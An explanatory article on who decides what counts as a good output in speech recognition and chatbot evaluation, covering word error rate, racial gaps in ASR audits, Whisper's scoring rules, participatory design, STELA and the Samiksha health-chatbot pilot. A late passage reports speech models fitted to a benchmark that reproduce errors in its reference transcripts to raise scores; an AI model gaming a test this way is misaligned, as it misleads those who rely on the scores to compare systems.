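# Participatory methods for deciding what counts as a good AI output in speech and language technology

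## How outputs are scored and who set the rules

Participatory methods in speech and language technology let the people who use a system, or are affected by it, help decide what it should produce. Researchers survey or interview these people, or involve them in co-design, where participants help make materials such as a guide for labelling data. What counts as a correct transcript or a good answer has to be decided before testing, because researchers need that definition to report that a speech recogniser gets 10% of words wrong or that one chatbot answers better than another.

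Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into written text for uses such as captions, dictation and voice assistants. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next, which lets them write text. The two technologies are merging. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts today's recognisers into three generations. The oldest map sound straight to letters. The second, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, also learn likely wording from the transcripts in their training data. The newest pass the audio into a ready-made large language model.

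Developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test material with an agreed scoring method. A speech benchmark consists of recordings, each paired with a reference transcript that a person has made and that testers treat as the right answer. Many papers call this transcript the "ground truth". One of the best-known benchmarks, LibriSpeech, contains recordings of people reading books aloud.

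Many different replies to a request for advice would be acceptable, so there is no equivalent of the reference transcript for scoring a chatbot's reply. Developers instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each, such as accuracy and tone from 1 to 5. Human raters can apply it, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that is prompted with the question, the reply and the rubric and returns a score. Like a reference transcript, a rubric can hide a choice. For example, a rubric may include the criterion "uses correct grammar" without specifying whose grammar. A reply in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, will then probably lose marks, and the final score will not show why.

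### Word error rate

The common score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript so that the two differ in as few places as possible, then counts the differences. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, an insertion (I) is a word that the reference lacks, and a deletion (D) is a word that the output lacks. With N words in the reference transcript,

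WER = (S + I + D) / N

A perfect match gives 0. There is no ceiling at 100%, since a system can insert more words than the speaker said.

Suppose a speaker says "I, I um think we should go" and a system writes "I think we should go". A verbatim reference transcript keeps every sound fragment, filler and repetition, so it has seven words, and the output is missing two of them. An intended-speech reference keeps only what the speaker meant to say, so it has five words, and the output matches all five. A second system that writes down everything, including the repeated "I" and the "um", has two insertions when scored against the intended-speech reference.

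| Reference transcript | System output | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended speech (5 words) | I think we should go | none | 0 |
| Verbatim (7 words) | I think we should go | 2 deletions | 2/7, or 29% |
| Intended speech (5 words) | I I um think we should go | 2 insertions | 2/5, or 40% |

On the same recording, the first system gets either every word right or more than a quarter of them wrong, depending on the reference. The second system's 40% looks worse than the first system's 29%, but each output differs from its reference by the same two words. The second system's percentage is higher because its errors are divided by the length of a shorter reference. Disfluencies are fillers, repetitions and other interruptions in the flow of speech. Everybody produces them, but people who stutter produce many more, so the choice of reference affects their scores most.

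Before scoring, testers usually apply text standardisation, which means cleaning the output and the reference by the same rules so that "$68 million" and "sixty-eight million dollars" count as a match. Some cleaning of this sort is unavoidable, but there is no sharp line between a difference in formatting and a difference in what the transcript records. Removing "um", for example, could count as a change to either.

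WER also counts every word alike. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), whose audit concerned people with the language disorder aphasia, give an example in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. If a speaker says "the metrics", the outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50%, though only the first keeps the meaning. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai (2021) argued more broadly that WER takes no account of an error's context or effect. They ran 13 audio diaries from the Lothian region of Scotland through Google's recogniser, which left out "uh" and "um" and sometimes dropped repetitions. Social scientists wanted to use the diaries to study how people spoke as well as what they said, so for them the missing hesitations were lost data, though someone captioning a lecture might want them removed.

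WER has remained in use despite such complaints mainly because it makes results comparable. In the paper that introduced Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have proposed measures closer to human judgement, but none has caught on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes a free scoring program, sclite, and a single number makes progress easy to follow. According to the Whisper paper, the best WER on LibriSpeech fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% seven years later, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers. But a model's WER on LibriSpeech is a poor guide to its WER on other speech. In the same paper, Whisper and an older model both score 2.7% on LibriSpeech, but on interviews with African American speakers Whisper scores 16.2% and the older model 35.6%.

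### The 2020 audit of racial gaps

In March 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues made WER a test of fairness with *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group on the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. Averaged over the five systems, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best overall, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, the transcripts were useless for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

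The researchers acknowledged that the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so some of the difference could be regional. But region is a weak explanation, because error rates rose with the density of AAE features in a snippet, and in Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few such features, errors were about as low as among white Californians. On 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, error rates for Black speakers were again about twice as high. The researchers concluded that the fault lay mainly in the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sounds, and that the developers had probably trained it on too little speech from Black people. *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, includes the finding among risks that the five companies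 did not disclose either before or afterwards (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026).

The companies have since replaced the systems behind these figures. Later audits find lower error rates, but most still find a gap. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across the 2022 versions of four commercial systems, mean WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers, though IBM's system showed no gap. But the study had only four speakers in each ethnic group, all reading word lists, which is too few to estimate the size of any gap reliably. Other audits cover more dialects. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises one by Wassink and colleagues, in which systems did even worse on Yakama and Chicano English than on African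 American English. It also summarises one by Harris and colleagues, in which systems did worst on women who spoke minority dialects. In the 2020 audit, systems had done worse on Black men than on Black women, so the pattern by gender does not look stable.

The most recent figures come from Ginjala and colleagues, who tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers out of any ethnic group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, one of the newest models, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. It had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine models, but also the widest gap in relative terms. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 35% from 2020, because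 read sentences are much easier to recognise than free conversation.

All of these audits measure how far each group's output differs from one fixed text. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues cleaned transcripts made by human experts. They changed "aks" to "ask", because no recogniser spells it "aks", and "gonna" to "going to". They deleted fillers and expletives, because the five systems handled them differently. These choices are reasonable for comparing products fairly, but they let the existing software's output partly determine what counted as correct. The listed rules did not change grammar. One speaker said "he a pastor", which is regular AAE. A system that wrote "he's a pastor" would have one error in three words by this reference, but none by a reference in Mainstream US English, the prestige variety that most systems produce by default.

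Recognisers get more of Black speakers' words wrong, and this racial gap is not an artefact of the reference. It persisted on the 206 identical phrases, and it persists when everybody reads the same sentences from a screen, where there is hardly any room to argue about the right transcript. The audits leave open how a system should write the words once it has recognised them.

### How cleaning rules became a default

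Radford and colleagues faced the cleaning problem on a larger scale because they wanted to test Whisper on many benchmarks, each with its own transcript conventions, without first adapting it to any of them. They wrote a long set of standardisation rules and published the code with the model. The English rules delete anything in brackets and the words "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um", expand contractions, turn British spellings into American ones and write numbers as digits.

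In the earlier example, these rules remove the "um" from the verbatim reference, which leaves six words. The output "I think we should go" now lacks only the repeated "I", so WER drops from 29% to 1/6, or 17%. The rules ignore fillers, which nearly all speakers use, but still count repetitions, which are typical of stuttering.

The team looked for patterns in which plain WER penalized Whisper for a difference they judged harmless, and wrote a rule for each. The rules cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets. Because rules built around one system might favor it, the team also rescored the outputs with the rules from the 2020 audit. The choice of rules made little difference on most datasets, but on three, the team's own rules helped Whisper noticeably more than its competitors. The team also said they were not claiming that the resulting text was "more 'correct' in any measure".

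Whisper's developers wrote that they used a much shorter list of rules for languages other than English because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do better. One of these rules replaces every character that Unicode classes as a mark with a space. In Hindi and many other Indian languages, vowel signs are marks, so the rule breaks up ordinary words before scoring begins. Manohar and Pillai (2024) examined the routines that Whisper and several other leading systems use to prepare text for scoring, and documented the unintended effects of such rules on scores in Indic scripts.

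Accounts differ on where the English rules came from. Mei and colleagues, who include Allison Koenecke, the leader of the 2020 audit, write that OpenAI based its package on the audit's cleaning steps. The Whisper paper describes the audit's rules as "independently developed" and treats them as an outside check. Both sets of rules drop fillers and reconcile informal spellings with standard ones, but they differ in places. For example, the audit turned digits into words, while Whisper's rules turn words into digits. OpenAI's team had the audit's code, because they used its script to prepare one of their test sets. Some borrowing seems likely, but how much is unclear from the published record.

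The default standard, the definition of a good output that applies when nobody has chosen another, consists of the scoring rules and what a system writes when a user switches it on without adjusting it. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with whatever transcripts came attached, and did little to standardise them. The model picked up the conventions in those transcripts. Early versions, for instance, tended to add guesses at speakers' names because many web transcripts include names, and the developers had to train the model to stop. A recogniser can likewise tidy up hesitant speech because people who write captions usually do, even if nobody decided that it should.

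When Mei and colleagues collected transcripts in October 2023, most commercial services removed fillers automatically, but Amazon's kept both fillers and word fragments. Whisper sometimes deleted repeated words. Because of these differences, the scoring rules could change which service ranked higher. On their recordings, Whisper beat Amazon's service with light cleaning but lost to it with heavy cleaning.

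The current rules come from a fairly small number of researchers and engineers, who wrote them to make scores comparable and were mostly open about the rules' limits. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research across several disciplines, draws on work by Nina Markl that describes ASR practitioners as "language managers" who often enforce standard norms. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a tension between standardising language and accepting that it comes in many legitimate forms. The tension is practical as well as moral, because using one reference for everybody makes it possible to show that a recogniser fails Black speakers twice as often as white ones, but that reference may not match what some of those speakers want on the page. Should the reference transcript or rubric be chosen by the developers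 and benchmark makers who choose it now, by the people whose speech the system transcribes, or by each user separately?

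## How surveys, interviews and workshops become scoring rules

Researchers who want affected people to help choose a reference transcript or a rubric take most of their methods from participatory design. Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in the computer systems employers were introducing.

### From union projects to AI

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started its own research on computerised planning and control in 1970. *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn's first-hand history of the movement, describes the original plan as quite conventional. Two researchers and two union staff members would study a few systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, while local unions at four workplaces acted as reference groups. But members could not apply the findings in their daily work, so the project let the local unions pick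 the problems and had the researchers assist them. Groups of workers met for two or three hours at least twice a week and started with problems everybody on the shop floor knew. The best-known outcome was a series of agreements with employers. The national agreement, from April 1975, required managers to tell employees about new computer systems early and in language non-specialists could understand.

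The Swedish project DEMOS, which also began in 1975, ran into the problem of who chooses the questions. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, managers were introducing a planning system that split repairs into tiny timed steps, such as fetching a tool or removing a washer. Each of the managers' project groups included at least one union representative, but the groups never discussed how the shop should plan its work. After two years the union turned to the DEMOS researchers, at first only to have them check the timings. The union and the researchers came to agree that the system's threat to workers' skills mattered far more. A survey about the timings could have missed this main objection even if the answers were accurate.

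The UTOPIA project, which started in 1981, brought newspaper workers and researchers together to design tools for laying out pages. The researchers first tried to explain their ideas with diagrams of information flows, but this didn't work. Building mock-ups and letting the workers lay out pages on them worked much better. People can often show what good work looks like more easily than they can define it, which is a reason to show them sample transcripts or chatbot replies instead of asking about "accuracy" in general.

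UTOPIA attracted attention in North America. Bødker and Pekkola recount that Lucy Suchman and others began a series of Participatory Design Conferences there. *Creating Conditions Participation* includes a criticism from within the field that the experience of taking part often stays with the people directly involved and lasts only as long as the project.

In AI research, participation has usually been brief. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods. In 68 of the projects, researchers asked people for their preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods. In 57 of these, they met the participants only once. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence technical choices such as the type of model or what it should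 optimise. If researchers hold only one session, they have to turn what participants said into a rule afterwards, and can't ask them whether the rule is right.

### What each method can establish

In a rating survey, people place an output on a scale, such as from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate". With a decent sample, this shows how common an opinion is and whether groups differ. But ratings tend to cluster in one part of the scale. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,000 ratings of machine-written text in Indian languages on a scale from 0 to 2, and only 27 were zeros. The researchers took this as a sign of high quality, and it may be, but it also means that raters almost always used only two of the three points. People also use scales differently, so one person's 5 can mean the same as another's 6.

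When participants write the survey items themselves, large surveys can also produce too many items for each person to vote on. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), researchers asked a representative sample of the US public which outcomes a chatbot should aim for or avoid in sensitive conversations, including ones about suicide. They got more than 1,000 statements and used a model to predict the missing votes. They then combined real and predicted votes for groups defined by age, religion, party and other traits. Part of the recorded public support is therefore estimated, and the estimates are presumably least reliable for small groups with few real votes.

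Forced choices, in which people see two outputs and pick the better one, avoid some of the problems with rating scales. They can reveal a difference between two replies that would both get top marks. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) also reports that raters in Samiksha, an Indian project to build a test of health chatbots with community input, found comparisons quicker and easier than ratings. But the winner may still be bad, and the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater liked its facts, its tone or just its length.

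Researchers also decide which options people see. Delgado and colleagues point out that ranking methods assume that what people want is among the options offered. A speaker asked to choose between a verbatim transcript and an intended-speech transcript may pick the second but want one that keeps repeated words and drops broken-off sounds. Combining people's choices can also fail, even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three transcripts as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no favourite.

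Scenario questions ask people what they would want in a particular situation. The same speaker might want "um" and repeated words removed from a text message but kept in a witness statement, and a general question about transcripts would miss that difference. Researchers can also use scenarios to ask about products that don't exist yet. In *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023), focus groups discussed scenarios that each came with one or two sample conversations between a person and a support agent. The weakness of scenarios is that people have to predict how they would react in a situation they are not in.

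People risk nothing by making such predictions, and what they predict can differ from what they do. When Samiksha's participants made up questions for a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, the questions were often calm requests for information. Hamna and colleagues note that logs from real health chatbots tend to contain more urgent questions about particular situations. One of the organisations they interviewed had built a chatbot for health workers, but the workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of preference. Somebody may put up with a tidied transcript because the setting to change it is hard to find, and people whose speech a recogniser handles badly may stop using it and so no longer appear in its logs. A fairer check would be to let people use different output styles and see which one they still choose after a few weeks.

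In a semi-structured interview, the researcher has a list of topics but follows up whatever seems important. This helps uncover considerations that nobody thought to put in a survey, but it is a poor way to find out how many people share them. Samiksha's researchers had planned tightly structured interviews that would yield sample questions with ideal answers. They soon switched to freer conversations and heard, for example, that some patients put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Condensing the notes from these conversations took more work and left more room for the researchers' own judgement.

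Focus groups add argument between participants. In a deliberative focus group, people also hear reasons for and against a position, and can change their minds. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used such groups to draw up rules for chatbots. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They held eight 90-minute online sessions, two for each group.

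Experts on online abuse listed typical themes for each group, and the researchers generated hundreds of conversations on each theme by prompting a language model to play both a hostile user and a chatbot. They chose six to ten conversations for each session, leaving out any that were plainly harmless or plainly offensive. Participants rated most of these on a seven-point scale before the session and explained their ratings. In the session, they discussed each conversation with a moderator and then rated it again, without the others seeing their scores.

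In one sample, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry ruled out a scholarship. Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from pursuing higher education. One suggested that it should have said it could not tell whether the engineer was eligible and pointed to someone who could. A rating of 2 out of 7 would have recorded the disapproval but not this suggestion.

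Discussion can distort ratings. Participants who change their rating after it may have heard a good argument or given in to a confident speaker. Private ratings reduce the pressure to conform but don't remove it. The choice of samples also influenced the discussion. Bergman and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking participants in each group's first session what was missing and using their answers to pick samples for the second.

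The newspaper workers who laid out pages on mock-ups were doing co-design, and researchers have since used it with people who stutter to make labels for stuttered speech. Participants who write a labelling guide have to settle the awkward cases themselves, so less depends on how a researcher interprets their comments. But co-design takes a lot of time, so it is limited to small numbers of people who can spare it. The organisations in Samiksha could manage a few hour-long sessions over the whole project, but not the work of writing model answers or applying a detailed rubric. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, which would leave them no time for their own lives.

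### From an answer to a scoring rule

Someone has to decide how to turn the results of a survey, interview or workshop into a score. Suppose 100 people who stutter answer a survey, and 70 want transcripts without repeated words while the other 30 want their repetitions kept. A benchmark maker could use an intended-speech reference transcript, which leaves out the repetitions, for everybody. They could also keep two references, one with repetitions and one without, and report a score for each. The survey result is compatible with both approaches.

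An annotator labelling a speaker's "no, no, I'm fine" has to decide whether the second "no" is a stutter, a hesitation or emphasis. The participants may never have discussed such a case, so whoever writes the labelling guide decides how to label it.

Researchers turn participants' remarks about individual outputs into rules that apply to all outputs. In STELA, two of the authors took notes in the sessions and sorted the comments, then each drafted rules separately before comparing results. A participant's complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The two also kept rules that only one of them had drafted, which was a sensible way to avoid losing anything but meant that a rule could rest on a single person's remark.

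The researchers then merged similar rules from different groups, which changed some of the wording. One rule from the women's sessions was that a chatbot should not make "too many assumptions" about the user. After it was combined with rules from two other groups, it barred any assumption about the user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user had stated them. The merged rule is much stricter, and a useful assistant would probably break it often.

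The finished list had 38 rules. Four outside experts compared the rules with the participants' own words. This was a safeguard, but the participants did not check the rules themselves. A further review looked at safety practice, law and human rights. The authors left its advice out of the list because that advice was not meant to follow the participants' wishes.

Bergman and colleagues then compared their STELA list with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories. Rules about being impartial made up 21% of STELA's entries, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules against causing harm made up 11% of STELA's entries and between 31% and 73% of each developer's. Participants also asked for sources, for context and for some humility on complicated questions.

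The difference in emphasis looks real because it also appears in what participants said. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on how finely each list splits its rules, and because participants were reacting to a few borderline conversations about their own communities. They had no particular reason to bring up weapons or privacy, so the absence of those topics does not show that they considered them unimportant. STELA also acknowledges that it was neither fully deliberative, since the groups did not have to reach agreement, nor fully participatory, since participants did not propose the rules.

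Weights and pass marks get even less discussion than wording. If a rubric has four criteria and the score is their sum, each counts for a quarter, even if nobody chose that weighting. A pass mark determines which scores are good enough. The 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues set the cut-off between usable and useless transcripts at half the words wrong. A person who dictates medical notes might want a far stricter limit, while somebody searching old recordings might accept a looser one. Researchers need to ask people about such trade-offs, for example whether they would accept a slower reply if it were more accurate, and people can answer these questions.

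In nearly all these examples, researchers translated what participants said into rules. Developers who don't consult anybody also have to choose criteria, and often do so for convenience. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, quotes a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because these criteria were "simple and memorable". Consultation gives researchers better material to work from, and if they keep the original comments, as Bergman and colleagues did, others can check how far a rule differs from them.

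### Samiksha from start to finish

Samiksha is a useful case because its researchers turned interviews into scores and published most of the steps. Microsoft Research India ran the pilot between June and August 2025 jointly with Karya, which pays people in low-income communities for data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US group that involves the public in decisions about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project explained the motive in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*: laboratories in San Francisco, working mainly from English-language data, shape how chatbots answer people elsewhere.

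The researchers began by interviewing representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched chatbots. The organisations were not paid. Two researchers held each interview, one asking questions and the other taking notes, without recording it. They asked what people want to know about their health, when a chatbot might mislead them and what an ideal one would be like. They also showed the interviewees hypothetical questions and asked for "green flags" and "red flags" in possible replies.

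The researchers drew 15 topics from the notes and grouped them into eight themes: access to care, injuries and infectious disease, chronic conditions, wellness habits, reproductive health, maternal health, children's health and care of older people. Karya then recruited 15 data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, to write questions on these themes and in a catch-all category. They earned 10 rupees a question and wrote 810 in all, 270 in each language.

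Many of the questions would never appear in a translated medical exam. One writer, whose relatives were pressing for a second child, had given birth by Caesarean section six years earlier and wanted to know the risks of a vaginal birth this time. Another had dengue and had heard that papaya leaves would help. A third wanted to complain about a public health centre that charged for everything.

The researchers shaped this material too. Coordinators sent back questions that sounded generic or like a textbook. The examples they handed out also influenced the questions, and one about snakebite prompted several about rat bites. The team had also taken 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs and had the workers adapt them to each language. It left these out of the scoring because many came from longer conversations and made little sense alone, so the test consisted entirely of invented questions.

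The team put the 810 questions to three models, Sarvam-M (from an Indian company), Qwen3-235B (from Alibaba) and Llama-3.1-405B (from Meta), which produced 2,430 replies. All replies had the same word limit so that length would not sway the raters. The team did not write reference answers, because good ones would have needed a great deal of medical experts' time and many of the questions had no single right answer.

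Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each reply "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. They also compared replies in pairs and picked the one they personally preferred, with no guidance on what made a reply good. They recorded a voice note explaining each decision. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same tasks in writing. The researchers included Sarvam-M partly to see whether it would favour its own replies.

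### How human and machine scores compared

The LLM judges gave nearly everything close to full marks. Human scores were lower and, relative to their average, varied about four times as much. For individual replies, human scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with those of either LLM judge, which means they shared less than 2% of their variation. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40, sharing about 16%. The match between human and LLM scores was worst on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's scores had no detectable relation to the human ones.

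Hamna and colleagues conclude that LLM judges cannot replace human raters in this setting. That is probably right, but the correlation of 0.13 is hard to interpret. If a judge gives almost every reply top marks, its scores vary little, which can lower the correlation. The researchers also report no figure for how well the human raters agreed with one another. If two raters' scores for the same replies correlated at only 0.2, a judge that perfectly tracked what the raters had in common would still correlate with either one at about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. Disagreement among the raters could therefore explain a correlation of 0.13 by itself only if they hardly agreed at all.

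The missing figure matters more for interpreting the spread in human scores. The researchers treat this spread as a sign of finer judgement, and the raters did mark replies down for missing information, subtle errors and clumsy language that the LLM judges tended to overlook. But some of the spread may come from raters using the three options differently. It was widest in Malayalam, where the researchers suggest that the language of the replies may have been more ambiguous or the raters less familiar with the task.

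LLM judges can look better when agreement is measured as the percentage of identical scores. In *UPDESH*, Chitale and colleagues reported this percentage for GPT-4o and human raters scoring texts in five Indian languages. Agreement was strong on whether a text was toxic and weaker on whether it sounded like plausible language. However, the researchers point out that hardly any of the texts were toxic. Two scorers who mark everything "not toxic" agree 100% of the time, even if neither could recognise toxic text.

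In their average ratings, human and LLM judges ranked Samiksha's three models in roughly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. In pairwise comparisons, however, human raters favoured Qwen3 in all three languages, though only slightly in Malayalam, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M in all three. According to the paper's text, Sarvam-M as a judge favoured Qwen3's replies over its own, but according to a caption, both LLM judges favoured Sarvam-M, so the test for self-preference is inconclusive.

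These rankings date from 2025 and don't show how current models or judges would do, but the disagreement between GPT-4o and the human raters matters for longer. The researchers propose that LLM judges do most of the ranking and humans check the most important cases, since collecting tens of thousands of human ratings would be slow and expensive. In their own study, this would have worked for finding the weakest model, but a developer who relied on GPT-4o to choose between the best two would have picked the one the human raters liked less.

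### Who wrote the rubric, and who judged the medicine

The civil-society organisations did not write the four criteria. The researchers distilled them from the interviews, and a good deal disappeared on the way.

| What the organisations asked for | Nearest criterion in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing details before answering | None; each test was one question and one reply |
| Relatable, accessible language | Clarity and fluency, including correct grammar |
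| Enough information without overwhelming people | Completeness and conciseness |
| A reassuring tone that does not prescribe | None |
| Attention to family and social circumstances | None, unless a rater counted it as helpfulness |
| Complete facts with references (one organisation) | Accuracy, as a general impression |

A chatbot that began by asking a patient's age and symptoms, as the organisations wanted, would probably have lost marks for completeness. The clarity criterion also required correct grammar without specifying whose grammar counted as correct, although the organisations had stressed that chatbots need to cope with dialect.

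The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring, even slightly optimistic answer that sent the person to a nearby clinic, while another prioritised complete facts. The organisations reported that community health workers liked short answers, whereas patients and carers wanted longer ones. The rubric combines completeness and conciseness in one criterion, so a health worker and a patient could both have good reasons for giving the same reply opposite scores. The average score would suit neither of them, and their disagreement would look like noise in the data.

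Accuracy is a more serious problem, because a wrong answer about dengue or pregnancy can injure someone. Under "Accuracy (General Perception)", raters who were not medical experts judged from general knowledge whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct. They told the researchers that they found this hard and felt surer about clarity, relevance and conciseness. Someone who believes that papaya leaves cure dengue could honestly give full marks to a reply that recommends them. The scores therefore measure whether a reply convinces people, which is useful to know, but a convincing reply can be dangerous. The low correlations don't show who was right about the medicine either, because the LLM judges also relied on general knowledge.

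Equal weights make this worse. Each of the four criteria earns 2 points for "yes", 1 for "somewhat" and 0 for "no", and the points are added up. A reply that is clear, relevant, complete and medically false can get 0 for accuracy and 2 for everything else, a total of 6 out of 8. A correct and clear reply that is a little thin gets 2 for accuracy, 2 for clarity and 1 for each of the other criteria, which is also 6. Few patients would call those two replies equally good. A minimum score for accuracy would separate them, provided that someone qualified had judged the accuracy.

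Developers can bring in domain experts, as OpenAI did for its benchmark on Indian culture in 12 languages (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). A doctor can check a claim about dengue but may be a poor judge of whether a worried parent in a village could follow the reply or afford what it recommends. Hamna and colleagues accept that they need a separate expert rubric for accuracy and safety, which would leave lay raters to judge what they know best.

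The project has grown since the pilot to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations, according to a Microsoft page, and Karya describes questions from several fields. For the larger version, Hamna and colleagues planned to invite and pay civil-society organisations to review the questions and rubrics and recommend experts.

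## The case for one shared standard

The Samiksha pilot took three months and 26 data workers to compare three chatbots. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers that Hugging Face launched in 2023, covered 86 systems by March 2026, and a developer can add another by submitting a script. Supporters of a common default standard start from this difference in effort and scale. They argue that developers, buyers and critics need a fixed point of comparison, whether or not one kind of transcript suits everybody.

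### How the leaderboard compares systems

The leaderboard's main English ranking averages WER over eight test sets, which include audiobooks, TED talks, meetings, earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that the meeting transcripts keep disfluencies while LibriSpeech's audiobook transcripts omit them, and that recognisers differ in the same way. The maintainers therefore clean all outputs and references with rules that closely follow Whisper's, removing fillers and ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

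Developers submit their script and results, and the maintainers rerun the script before they update the ranking. Contributors had added 56 models this way by March 2026. Scoring is cheap because it needs no human judgement once the reference transcripts exist. It also makes progress easy to see. The top system, from Cohere Labs, had an average WER of 5.4%, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3.

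Critics of the industry also need a common measure, and the 2020 audit of racial gaps relied on one. The leaderboard's ranking for long recordings includes CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, so a recogniser that handles African American English badly ranks lower there.

A shared test also makes it harder for vendors to choose the comparison that favours them. In 2024 the transcription company Rev released a recogniser called Reverb, and *Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Whisper. On two collections of earnings calls that Rev had transcribed itself, Reverb had error rates of 7.6% and 11.4%, against Whisper's 13.7% and 18.5%. On GigaSpeech, which Rev had not transcribed, and using the leaderboard's scripts, the research version of Reverb did worse than Whisper, at 11.1% against 10.0%. Rev published both results and blamed the second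 on GigaSpeech's short clips, which average under six seconds. That may well be right, but a customer who saw only the earnings-call results would not have known that Reverb did worse on another test.

Vendors have some influence over the shared standard. Three of the nine people who wrote the leaderboard paper work for NVIDIA, which had more models in the ranking than any other organisation. But OpenAI's models have not stayed near the top, even though the leaderboard's cleaning rules are based on those of OpenAI's Whisper.

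A more serious problem is that developers can fit their models to the test. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird examined 11 open models in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. In one recording from the European Parliament test set, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the models left it out too. When a generic synthetic voice said the same sentence, all 11 included the missing words. The six could evidently recognise the words, but seem to have used the sound of the original recording to predict the reference transcript.

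The researchers flagged possible mistakes in about 3% of the words in that test set's references. Models that had adapted to the benchmark reproduced these mistakes 18% to 30% of the time. A model that reproduced 30% of them would gain roughly 0.9 percentage points on this test set and 0.1 on the average of all eight test sets. That 0.1 is larger than the 0.05-point gap between the top two systems in March 2026, so their order means very little.

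Hugging Face took part in this research and has responded in ways that supporters of shared standards would approve of. It added a leaderboard tab that shows how closely each model is fitted to the tests. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) also introduced about 30 hours of private recordings from two data companies. The default ranking still excludes these recordings, partly because the same companies sell training data to developers. I count this episode in favour of openness, since outsiders could check the models only because the original recordings and references were public.

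### Do readers want tidy text?

The leaderboard removes fillers only for scoring, but many products also remove them from what users see. Supporters of a tidy default say most readers want this anyway, and Rev has some evidence for it. Rev's Reverb has a setting that runs from fully verbatim to fully non-verbatim, and Bhandari and colleagues write that caption readers preferred the style produced at the halfway point. In their example, a speaker starts with "and and if you if you try". The halfway setting drops the second "and" but keeps the repeated "if you", while the non-verbatim setting removes both repetitions.

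This is a vendor's finding about its own product, and Rev doesn't say how many readers were involved or what they compared. If the finding holds, it supports light tidying rather than the fully cleaned version.

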